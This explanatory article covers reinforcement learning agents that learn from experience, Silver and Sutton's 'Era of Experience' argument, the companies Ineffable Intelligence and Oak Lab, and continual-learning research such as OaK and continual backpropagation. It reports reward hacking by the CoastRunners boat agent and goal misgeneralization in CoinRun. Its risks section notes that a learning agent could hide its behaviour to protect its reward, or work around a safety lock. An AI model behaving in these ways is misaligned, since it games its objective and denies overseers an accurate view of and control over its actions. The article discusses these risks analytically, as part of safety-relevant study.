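# AI agents that learn from their own experience: designs, evidence and control

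## Agents, rewards and the places where experience can be stored

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions that change it. Most AI systems in wide use acquired most of their abilities by imitation, learning to predict text that people had written. An agent can also learn from experience, which means the record of its own observations, its actions and their results. In the lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls this record "free" data because it comes from the system's ordinary operation. People disagree about how to build agents that learn this way and whether humans can keep control of them while they learn.

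### The loop of observation, action and reward

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands in a software project. Suppose someone asks it to fix a bug. It opens a file, which gives it an observation, and changes a line, which is an action. It then runs the project's tests, reads the output and changes another line. When all the tests pass, a script gives a reward of 1. At every earlier step, the reward is 0. A reward is a number, given after actions, that the learning process tries to increase. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to obtain more reward.

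An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In a coding agent, the policy is the language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A good policy earns reward over the whole task, so the quantity to increase is the return: all the reward from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less. If g is the discount, a number between 0 and 1, then

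return = r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …

With g = 0.9, the return is 1 if the test suite passes on the next action and 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, if it passes on the fifth. The discount therefore gives shorter repairs a higher return.

An agent may also have a value function, a world model or both. A value function is a learned estimate of the return still to come from a given situation. An error message that names the faulty line has a higher value than an unexplained crash, although neither has earned any reward yet. A world model learns to predict the effects of the agent's actions, for instance that deleting a certain function will break three other files. An agent with a world model can compare edits before making any.

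The script that issues the reward contains no information about which edit would have been right. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective by one of the field's founders, uses this lack of information to distinguish reinforcement learning from imitation. In supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, the error measures the gap between the output and a known correct output. A reward only evaluates what the system did. Barto compares it to a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing what a better one would have been. An agent can therefore find solutions that its designers never thought of, but it learns slowly because a single number carries much less information than a corrected answer.

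### Learning before the outcome is known

Suppose the coding agent makes forty edits and the tests pass after the last. Which edits deserve the credit? The most direct method is to wait for the end and then move the value of every situation along the way toward the return that actually followed. Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results on an alternative, temporal-difference learning, which makes a correction after every step:

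V(s) ← V(s) + a·[r + g·V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the situation the agent just left, r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the estimated value of the new situation, and a is the step size, which sets how far one observation can move the estimate.

Say the agent starts from a failing test that it cannot explain, with a value of 0.5. It adds a line that prints intermediate results and runs the test again, and now the output points to one function. From earlier tasks the agent has learned to value such situations at 0.8. The step earned no reward. With g = 0.9 and a = 0.1, the sum goes as follows:

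- The new evidence suggests a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the old situation.
- That is 0.22 more than the estimate of 0.5.
- A tenth of the difference is 0.022, so the new value is 0.522.

The agent can update its estimate while the bug is still there and the repair may fail, because its latest guess is better informed than the one it made a step earlier and can be used to correct it. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. After 25 minutes the driver is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. A method that waits for the outcome can correct the original estimate only once the driver is home, while the temporal-difference method starts moving it from 30 toward 50 minutes during the jam.

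Correcting one guess with another is risky because if 0.8 was too high, the error carries over into the value of the earlier situation. The end of the task ties the estimates to real outcomes. When the tests pass, r is 1 and no further situation follows, so the target for that last step contains no guess. Over many tasks, the effect of this known reward spreads back step by step to the values of earlier situations.

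The quantity in square brackets can also train the policy. If it is positive, the step went better than expected, and the learning process makes that action more likely in similar situations; if it is negative, the process makes the action less likely. In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson built a system that used this method to learn to balance a pole. Many developers today train language models without a learned value function, and instead score each attempt at a task relative to other attempts at the same task.

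### Exploration and its price

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will keep repeating the first thing that worked. If the coding agent once fixed a bug by rewriting a whole file, it may never learn that a one-line change would have been enough. To find better actions it has to explore, which means trying actions with lower estimated values, even though most of them will be worse.

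An agent's slow learning and early mistakes hardly matter in a simulator. Barto describes how his student Robert Crites trained programs to dispatch four elevators in a simulated ten-floor building. Training each program took four days on a 1990s workstation and covered 60,000 hours of simulated elevator traffic. In a real building, the same experience would have taken almost seven years, and passengers in the first months would have depended on a controller that had barely begun to learn. The learned policy beat the best rival methods that Barto and Crites knew of in simulation, but nobody ever tried it in an actual building.

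The coding agent faces the same difference. If it wipes the database in a disposable copy of the project, the copy can be restarted, but the same command on the company's live system destroys the real database. Real environments also can't be sped up, and many can't be reset. Barto pointed out that the most notable successes of reinforcement learning up to 2019 had all taken place in simulation, and that designers who let an agent learn in the physical world must prevent harm during the learning as well as afterwards. Preventing harm during learning is harder, because exploration means taking actions whose results are not yet known.

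### Where a lesson can end up

The coding agent might waste an hour before discovering that this project's tests fail unless someone starts the database first. That lesson can be stored in three places.

Developers can store an agent's experience in the model's weights before release. They collect the trajectory (the recorded attempt from first observation to last), train the model on it together with many others, and ship the result as the next version. Every user then benefits, though perhaps months later, and the model probably won't retain a detail about one company's database when it trains on so many trajectories.

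The system can instead change its weights during use. Google's Titans design does this on a small scale. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, Titans places a small memory network beside a larger core model. The small network updates its weights whenever something surprising happens, while the core model's weights stay fixed.

The remaining option is to leave the weights unchanged and store the lesson as text outside the model, so that only the model's input changes. For example, the agent writes "start the database before running the tests" into a file. The harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts, adds the file to the model's input at the start of the next session. A collection of such notes or code, written from past trajectories and read in later tasks, is called an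 experience store.

Most language models in use have fixed weights, so they depend on training before release and on the text they are given. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, and when it seems to remember a user, it is looking up stored notes. Transformer gives several reasons for keeping weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to produce racist output, and well-meaning users could gradually undo its original training without noticing. The safe way to update a model is to retrain it on the old material along with the new, which is far too expensive to do after every conversation. Fixed weights also mean that people use the same version that the developers tested.

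The boundaries between these places are not always clear. With low-rank adaptation, developers train a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. This takes little compute and preserves the original model, but the extra weights cannot hold a large new skill. The word "learning" is also disputed. Transformer reserves it for changes in the weights, and compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on his body. That definition is too narrow for judging whether an agent improves with experience, because the agent with the note does start the database the next time. How far notes can replace changed weights has to be tested by experiment.

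### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

All of this assumes that the reward expresses what the designers want and that the agent learns to pursue it. Two old video-game experiments show each assumption failing.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. Obtaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

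DeepMind (2020) analysed the case as one of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. These extra rewards can change which policy is best. Here they made circling the policy with the highest return, so the agent had not learned badly, and a better learner would only have circled more efficiently. Shaping is safe if it penalises moving away from the goal as much as it rewards moving towards it, because a loop then brings no extra reward.

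The other failure is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with the right reward pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game. The reward was 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else, which was exactly what they wanted. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and the agent learned to dodge enemies and obstacles to get there. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was presumably easier to learn.

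Inspecting the reward would not have revealed the fault. More varied training largely removed it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. In an independent replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. This remedy works only if someone knows which two goals the training has failed to separate, which is easy when the goals are reaching a coin and reaching a wall.

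"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues noted that the agent might equally have been heading for the tall wall behind the coin, and they ran further tests before settling on "move right". The coin still had some influence, since the agent collected displaced coins somewhat more often than a policy that ignored coins would have.

### From backgammon to reasoning models

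Arthur Samuel's checkers program was learning from games against itself in the 1950s, but it was a later backgammon program that surprised Barto and many of his colleagues. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares a network trained on recorded expert games with one that began at random, played itself and applied a temporal-difference update at each move. Given only the raw board, the self-taught network matched the other after 200,000 games. With board features that Tesauro had designed by hand, it became much stronger, and a later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, trained on thousands of human games before it played itself (DeepMind, 2017). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped that stage and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had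 beaten the champion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, which was given only the rules. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and it lost none of 100 games against it. It learned from an enormous number of games in those four hours, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating them. The rules of chess also provide a perfect simulator and an indisputable winner, which few tasks outside games can offer.

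No program could score a letter or a legal argument the way the rules of chess score a checkmate, but the internet held a vast stock of human writing, so the leading laboratories trained models to imitate it. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model trained to predict text could pick up a new task from its input, with no change to its weights. Reinforcement learning had a smaller role. After the main training, developers used people's judgements of the model's answers as a reward to improve its behaviour. Reinforcement learning became central again in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by this method to reason at length before answering. Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because an answer key or a unit test can supply a verifiable reward, one that an automatic check computes without human judgement. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work,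 and Sutton have since argued in their essay on an "Era of Experience" that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions.

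## Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), divide the recent history of AI into periods. In an "era of simulation", agents surpassed people at games but could not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Training on human data then let language models handle tasks as different as writing a poem and suggesting a diagnosis. Silver and Sutton think that systems trained to imitate people lost the ability to make their own discoveries, such as the strategies AlphaZero found that changed how people play chess. They expect agents that learn from experience to regain this ability and still handle a wide range of tasks.

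### Why imitation runs out

Silver and Sutton's argument starts with the supply of data. Human writing is finite, and only part of it is still useful for training a strong model. They claim that developers have used up most of this part or soon will, and that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures for either claim. The slowdown is also hard to check from outside, because developers now combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and an improvement could come from either.

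Silver and Sutton also argue that more text would not be enough, because new theorems and technologies lie outside what people have already written. They imagine an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things. An agent trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas, which gave them knowledge that no text of the time contained.

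This argument is strongest for facts that nobody has yet observed. It is weaker for conclusions that follow from published work, because a model trained on the literature of two fields may connect them in a way that no specialist has. Silver and Sutton claim only that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics.

Silver and Sutton argue that having a model write its own training data would not be enough, because a strong learner will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for producing data. Experience does not have this limit, because an agent reaches new situations as it improves. For example, a coding agent cannot learn to make its programs fast until they run without crashing and it can measure their speed. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated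 a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software.

### Longer streams, wider action

Silver and Sutton expect four changes in how agents work. The first is that an agent will have one long stream of experience, whereas the chatbots they criticise handle short episodes and carry little or nothing between them. A tutoring agent could follow a language learner for years, notice which gaps persist and change its teaching. It could also accept worse results now for better ones later, for instance by spending a month on pronunciation even though next week's test covers only vocabulary.

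Such patience depends on the discount factor in the return. If the tutor acts once a day and the factor is 0.9, an exam result a year away counts for almost nothing. At 0.999, it keeps about 69 percent of its value. But a factor this close to 1 creates another difficulty, because hundreds of lessons then share the credit for one exam.

The second change is in what agents can do and observe. Language models at first only exchanged text with a user, and later learned to call other software and to operate a computer through the screen and controls that people use. Silver and Sutton expect agents to act next in the physical world through digital connections. For example, a science agent could run a robotic arm in a laboratory and read the results itself.

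### Why a human judge sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton's argument depends mostly on the third change, from human judgement to grounded rewards. When developers train a model on human preferences, an expert usually scores a proposed action before anyone has tried it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement.

Suppose an expert rates three plans for a poor sleeper at 8, 6 and 3 out of 10, but the plans would actually add 20, 30 and 60 minutes of sleep a night. An agent trained on the ratings learns to choose the first plan. More training only makes it choose that plan more reliably, because the training doesn't use the amount of sleep gained. An agent rewarded for time slept, as measured by a wristband, can discover that the third plan works best.

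The ceiling is set by what the expert can recognise as a good idea in advance. This is higher than the expert's own ability, since people can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had. Silver and Sutton say that an agent "usually" cannot pass this ceiling, and that an agent held below it will miss the strategies that human raters undervalue.

People can still supply a grounded reward by reporting a consequence. Someone who has eaten a cake and says whether it was tasty gives the agent evidence about the cake, while an expert who reads the recipe gives it a prediction. The prediction has the practical advantage of being available immediately. Measuring someone's sleep takes a night, and measuring a diet's effect on heart disease may take decades.

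Grounding a reward in a measured consequence removes the judge's errors of prediction, but someone must still decide which consequence matters. Silver and Sutton list profit, likes and power among the possible rewards. The CoastRunners score was a grounded reward too, since it came from events in the game and not from anyone's opinion of the steering, yet the boat went round in circles. Silver and Sutton propose to let users' feedback adjust the choice of consequence during learning.

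### Planning without human concepts

The fourth change is in how agents think before they act. Reasoning models work through problems in words, but Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for this. A system that learned how to think from experience might use symbols or streams of numbers that no person would choose. Reasoning learned from human examples can also repeat human mistakes, and more reasoning of the same kind may not expose them.

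Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with a world model. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, a health assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next. It would then compare its predictions with what happened and correct the model. Language models could still help, for instance by proposing actions or predicting their results.

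### From "The Bitter Lesson" to "Reward is enough"

Sutton had already argued in "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay, that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves defeated programs designed around human understanding of the game, and he found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep scaling with computing power.

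This lesson alone is not a reason to prefer experience over text. A language model is also a general learning method that improves with more computing power, and it replaced systems full of hand-written grammar rules. Silver and Sutton's 2025 argument depends on the further premise that human text holds a limited stock of human knowledge, while an agent can use more computing power to gain more experience.

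*Reward is enough* (2021), which Silver and Sutton wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, links reward to general ability. It hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger must recognise nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals. Its perception, planning, memory and social skill all serve one simple goal, and they develop because the environment is complicated enough to require them. The 2025 essay restates the hypothesis more cautiously, as "an argument" that a single reward signal may be sufficient.

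Peter Vamplew and colleagues published the best-known reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They objected to the assumption that reward can be a single number, since animals and people pursue several competing aims. For example, a delivery robot might have three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the routes' rewards are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two rewards is always at least 5, so no weight makes the balanced route the best.

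*Reward is enough* already outlines an answer, which is that a single number can express many kinds of trade-off, including an aversion to risk. If the robot's reward is the lower of its two scores, the routes earn 0, 0 and 4, so the robot does best by choosing the balanced one. This answers the objection that one number cannot express such a goal, but it does not answer the second objection from Vamplew and colleagues. They point out that somebody has to fix the trade-off before the agent learns, and that an agent maximising the resulting number will sacrifice whatever that number leaves out. If priorities change, the agent may have to learn again, while one that kept separate scores for speed and safety could reweigh them.

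The word "enough" also doesn't specify how long learning would take. EQT Ventures' *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*, an investor's case for Silver's new company, cites evolution, which produced minds capable of mathematics with no earlier intelligence to imitate. That took billions of years. The example supports the claim that learning from consequences can work, but it gives no reason to expect this approach to be faster or need fewer resources than starting from what people already know.

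### The risks, and a brake that may not hold

Silver and Sutton concede that their programme would increase some dangers. An agent that pursues a distant goal on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and so requires "a high bar of trust and responsibility". If it also stops thinking in human terms, people will find it harder to interpret. Both risks come from features that Silver and Sutton expect to make the agents powerful, so a developer cannot simply remove the risks and keep the rest of the design.

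Silver and Sutton also see some possible safety benefits. An agent that learns can adjust to a pandemic or work around a broken machine, while a fixed system may go on behaving as it did in training after the world has changed. The agent could also notice that its behaviour worries people and change it. But if its reward falls whenever someone expresses concern, it could protect that reward by hiding what it does as well as by behaving better. The ability to work around obstacles can also do harm, because a safety lock can obstruct a task just as a broken part does. Silver and Sutton also hope that people could correct a badly chosen reward before it does great harm, though they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

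Silver and Sutton also suggest that where progress depends on physical experience, the time needed to gain it may naturally slow AI self-improvement. For example, a new drug needs trials in patients, which can't be finished overnight however clever its designer is.

Much of the experience in Silver and Sutton's own examples comes from software rather than the physical world. AlphaProof generated its hundred million proofs entirely in software, and they propose rewarding a materials agent with measurements from a simulator. Crites's simulated elevators provided experience about 600 times faster than a real building would have. An agent with a good world model could also practice by predicting the results of its actions.

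Waiting for real-world results does slow progress where simulators are poor. An agent that learned from a faulty simulation of the liver would design drugs for that simulation, and only a trial would expose the error. But someone who invents a better AI training method can test it on a computer, and the wait depends largely on how many chips are available. The need for real-world results would therefore slow medicine more than it slowed AI self-improvement, which Silver and Sutton hoped it would restrain.

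### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton are now acting on their argument separately. Silver left Google DeepMind and leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round of any European start-up. By September it had recruited six senior people whom it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, announced that it would invest alongside the British Business Bank, and it also gives the company access to national supercomputers.

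The plan leaves less room for human data than the essay did. Silver and Sutton wrote of agents that learn "predominantly" from experience, and their main example began with human proofs. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, an investment firm that co-led the funding round, describe a "superlearner" that starts with no human data. They say it would learn from its actions "in a world built to teach it", beginning with elementary motor skills and ending with new science. That phrase suggests a simulated world, at least at the start. If so, the company must find a way to get from an artificial world to the real one, the problem that Silver and Sutton say ended the era of simulation.

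Judging by its backers' announcements, the company has so far published aims rather than evidence. Huang and Lin write that Silver "is proving" that agents can develop non-human ways of reasoning, but the figures they give are for AlphaGo Zero, from his years at DeepMind. They call the timeline uncertain. Neither their announcement nor Sovereign AI's includes a safety commitment. When Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Ineffable as a company with "no product".

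In July, Nichols (2026) reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Sutton had founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. Both came from Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company. They intend their agent to "learn in real time without storing or replaying data", according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*. Their long-term target is a system with a trillion parameters (chiefly weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The reports of the launch describe no working system.

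Sutton and Javed seem to be moving in the opposite direction from Silver on simulation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore only ever an approximation, which the agent has to keep correcting for as long as it operates. On this view, an agent can start learning in a simulator, but simulation alone can't teach it everything it needs.

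Sutton has also become less confident about the available tools. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation for the breakthroughs they expected. At Oak Lab's launch he called current deep learning methods, the standard ways of training large neural networks, "weak and inefficient". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as saying these methods need "fundamentally new ideas" before they can support AI's more ambitious goals.

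## Architectures for agents that never stop learning

### Why a small agent has to keep changing

The big world hypothesis is Sutton and Javed's reason for building agents that learn as long as they run. Javed gave a strong version of it in a talk summarised by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023). He argued that on many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best policy or value function even with unlimited data.

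Suppose a delivery robot can store only one travel time for a corridor. The trip takes 10 seconds in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, when the corridor is crowded. A fixed estimate of 20 is off by 10 seconds on every trip. If the robot instead moves its estimate halfway toward each trip's actual time, it is off by 20 seconds on the first afternoon trip, then by 10, 5 and 2.5, and its average error over the first ten afternoon trips is about 4 seconds. Updating the estimate this way helps only when conditions change slowly enough for it to keep up. If the corridor alternated between clear and crowded from one trip to the next, the fixed estimate would do better.

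A robot with more memory could store both times and the hour at which to switch, and would have little left to learn about the corridor. Much of the disagreement over lifelong learning is about whether developers can keep solving the problem this way, with larger models and simulators. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton think they cannot, because the computing power that allows larger simulators also makes the world more complex. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed imagines the two largest AI systems in the world and points out that neither would have the capacity to model the other.

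*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same description of reality. If this is right, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds could act well in the real one without further learning.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) gave the big world hypothesis a mathematical form in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can carry out a computation inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The environment then has more capacity than any agent inside it. The agent aims for "interactivity", which means behaving in ever more complex ways that it can still predict from its past. In their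 experiments, they measure interactivity by how much lower the agent's prediction error is than that of an agent that has stopped learning.

Under this aim, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But the aim rewards an agent for finding new things to learn, so the result doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary job, such as delivering parcels, has to learn forever to do it well.

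### OaK

Sutton's design for a lifelong learner is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. It belongs to the Alberta Plan, a list of twelve research steps that he, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski drew up in 2022. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, says that every component of OaK learns continually and that every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent builds up abstract knowledge in five steps:

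1. It constructs a feature, a number that describes one aspect of its situation. For the delivery robot, a feature might be 1 at a certain door and 0 elsewhere.
2. It sets itself a subtask for that feature, such as getting to the door.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask. An option is a policy with a stopping rule, in this case a way of driving to the door and a rule for when to end the trip.
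4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts how much reward the trip will bring and where it will end.
5. It plans with these models, so that it can compare whole trips instead of single movements.

All the steps run in parallel. According to the blog galtay, which summarised the talk, the agent also ranks its features, creates subtasks only for the best ones, and records how useful everything has been. It also makes new features out of existing ones, so a robot that has learned about doors and corridors might form a feature for a whole floor.

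Sutton wants the agent to invent its own subtasks because designers can't foresee what it will need. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he illustrated this at MIT with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again or find out what a piece of string can do.

### Reaching a door without wasting energy

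Researchers had usually given agents subtasks that ignored the main reward, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest path. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the main reward and added a bonus for stopping where the feature is high. The agent looks for the option with the highest expected value of

r₁ + g·r₂ + … + gⁿ⁻¹·rₙ + gⁿ⁻¹·z(sₙ)

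where n is the number of steps before the option stops, g is the discount and sₙ is the situation in which it stops. The stopping value z is

z(s) = V(s) + (b − w)·x(s)

V(s) is the agent's usual estimate of the situation's value, x(s) is the feature, and w is the feature's current weight in that estimate. The bonus weight b is one of the highest values w takes over time. Being at the door is worth a lot when a parcel is waiting behind it and little at other times. Using this high weight lets the agent learn the trip to the door before a parcel arrives.

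Say that being at the door currently has a value of 2, all of it from the door feature, so that w = 2, and let b = 5. At the door, z is then 2 + (5 − 2) × 1 = 5. The robot can reach it over three squares of thick carpet, which cost 1 unit of energy each, or over six squares of smooth floor, which cost 0.1 each. With g = 0.9, the routes score as follows:

- Carpet: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 5 = 1.34
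- Smooth floor: −0.47 + 0.59 × 5 = 2.48

The robot therefore learns to take the longer route, whereas a shortest-path subtask would have sent it over the carpet. The stopping rule uses the same comparison. Halfway along the smooth floor, x is 0, so stopping there is worth only the usual value of that spot, say 1. Continuing to the door is worth about 3.8, so the robot keeps going.

The size of the bonus affects which route is better. With b = 100, the carpet scores 78.3 and the smooth floor 58.6, because the energy penalty is now tiny compared with the loss from arriving three steps later. Sutton and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid of two rooms, where the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for every step on a patch of bad ground. The option for reaching the doorway went around the patch when the bonus weight was 1, but straight through it when the weight was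 100.

In the same grid, the agent learned models of its actions and options from 50,000 steps of random wandering, then planned with them. Adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster than with single steps alone, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower. In a larger grid with four rooms and unreliable movement, reward-respecting options again led to the fastest planning of the four kinds of option Sutton and colleagues compared. Planning with single steps eventually caught up and finished slightly ahead, but this may mean little because the scores were the planner's own estimates of value.

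These experiments tested subtasks, options, models and planning, but not feature construction. Sutton and colleagues gave the agent one feature for each square and themselves chose the doorways as targets. They also ran the steps one after another and used linear estimates instead of a deep network. They wrote that methods for deciding which situations are worth planning about were "yet to be invented".

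In the 2025 talk, Sutton rated some parts of OaK as apparently done and others as needing continual deep learning first, meaning deep networks that keep learning reliably. According to galtay's notes, he had "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal" for some parts. At MIT in May 2026, he said that the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he could not show a large-scale example of OaK. Reliable continual learning is also an early step of the Alberta Plan, and he calls it almost the most important one because the later steps depend on it. His company, Oak Lab, is now working on it.

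### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A neural network that keeps training can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, loss of plasticity, or both. Suppose the delivery robot works in one building for a year and then moves to another. With catastrophic forgetting, it will no longer know its way around the first building when it returns. With loss of plasticity, after many such moves it will learn each new building more poorly than a new robot would. Preventing one fault does not prevent the other. Freezing the weights stops all forgetting but also all learning, while resetting the network restores its ability to learn but erases what it knew.

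Models forget because many pieces of knowledge share the same weights, so an update that fits a new example can spoil the answers to old ones. Javed says the makers of the coding tool Cursor avoid this by gathering data from many users and updating their model on the whole batch. Someone who wants to teach a personal copy of a model has only one stream of examples.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He proposes to cure it with the separate step sizes in OaK. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to change. Javed thinks developers could not simply add these step sizes to an existing language model, because a model has to learn them from the start, along with everything else. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) tests a related method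 for both problems. The method makes small changes to the parts of a network that contribute most to its performance, and larger, partly random changes to the parts that contribute least.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured loss of plasticity directly in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a revised version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a sequence of thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task the network had to learn to tell a new pair of object types apart. The tasks were about equally hard on average, so a network that kept its plasticity should have done as well on late tasks as on early ones. But accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which can't form complex features. Forgetting can't explain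 the drop, because the researchers tested the network only on the task it had just learned.

The *Nature* version includes an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which a network learned to recognise more and more kinds of object, five at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the time it had to recognise 100 kinds, it was about 5 percent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all of them.

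Dohare and colleagues' remedy is called continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating how each weight should change to reduce an error. It starts from random weights, and Sutton's explanation for the loss of plasticity is that training gradually uses up this initial variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding more:

- For each unit in the network, it keeps a running score of how much the unit contributes. The score is high if the unit's output and its outgoing weights are both large.
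- At regular intervals, it resets the lowest-scoring units and gives them new random incoming weights. In a layer of 500 units, a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per update would reset one unit every 20 updates.
- It sets the outgoing weights of a reset unit to zero, so the reset doesn't disturb the network's answers, and it protects the unit from another reset until training has had time to make it useful.

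Continual backpropagation kept networks plastic through the whole sequence of ImageNet tasks and helped in a reinforcement learning experiment. A standard technique that pulls all weights toward zero also greatly reduced the loss of plasticity, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. However, continual backpropagation does not solve forgetting. A unit that matters to a robot only in rare situations, such as a fire alarm, may have a low score for months and lose what it had learned just before the robot needs it.

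Researchers still disagree about why networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites several competing explanations. Some researchers blame units that no longer respond to any input. Others blame the shape of the error surface, which can become so flat in most directions that training has little gradient to follow. The cause matters in practice because resetting unresponsive units will not help much if most of the damage has another cause.

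Experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues from 2025 suggest that the problem remains open. They tested how well different networks could sustain interactivity, and ordinary deep networks did poorly. Deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps that make deep learning powerful, did better and improved further as they grew. The test was synthetic, but the results cast some doubt on the idea that larger models of the usual kind will become good lifelong learners.

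The tests may also be misleading. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue that existing benchmarks for continual learning change in unnatural ways and poorly represent the situation of a small agent in a big world. A sequence of unrelated pairs of ImageNet classes seems open to this criticism, because a real robot's surroundings usually change gradually and what it learned last month is often still useful.

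### Learning from each observation once

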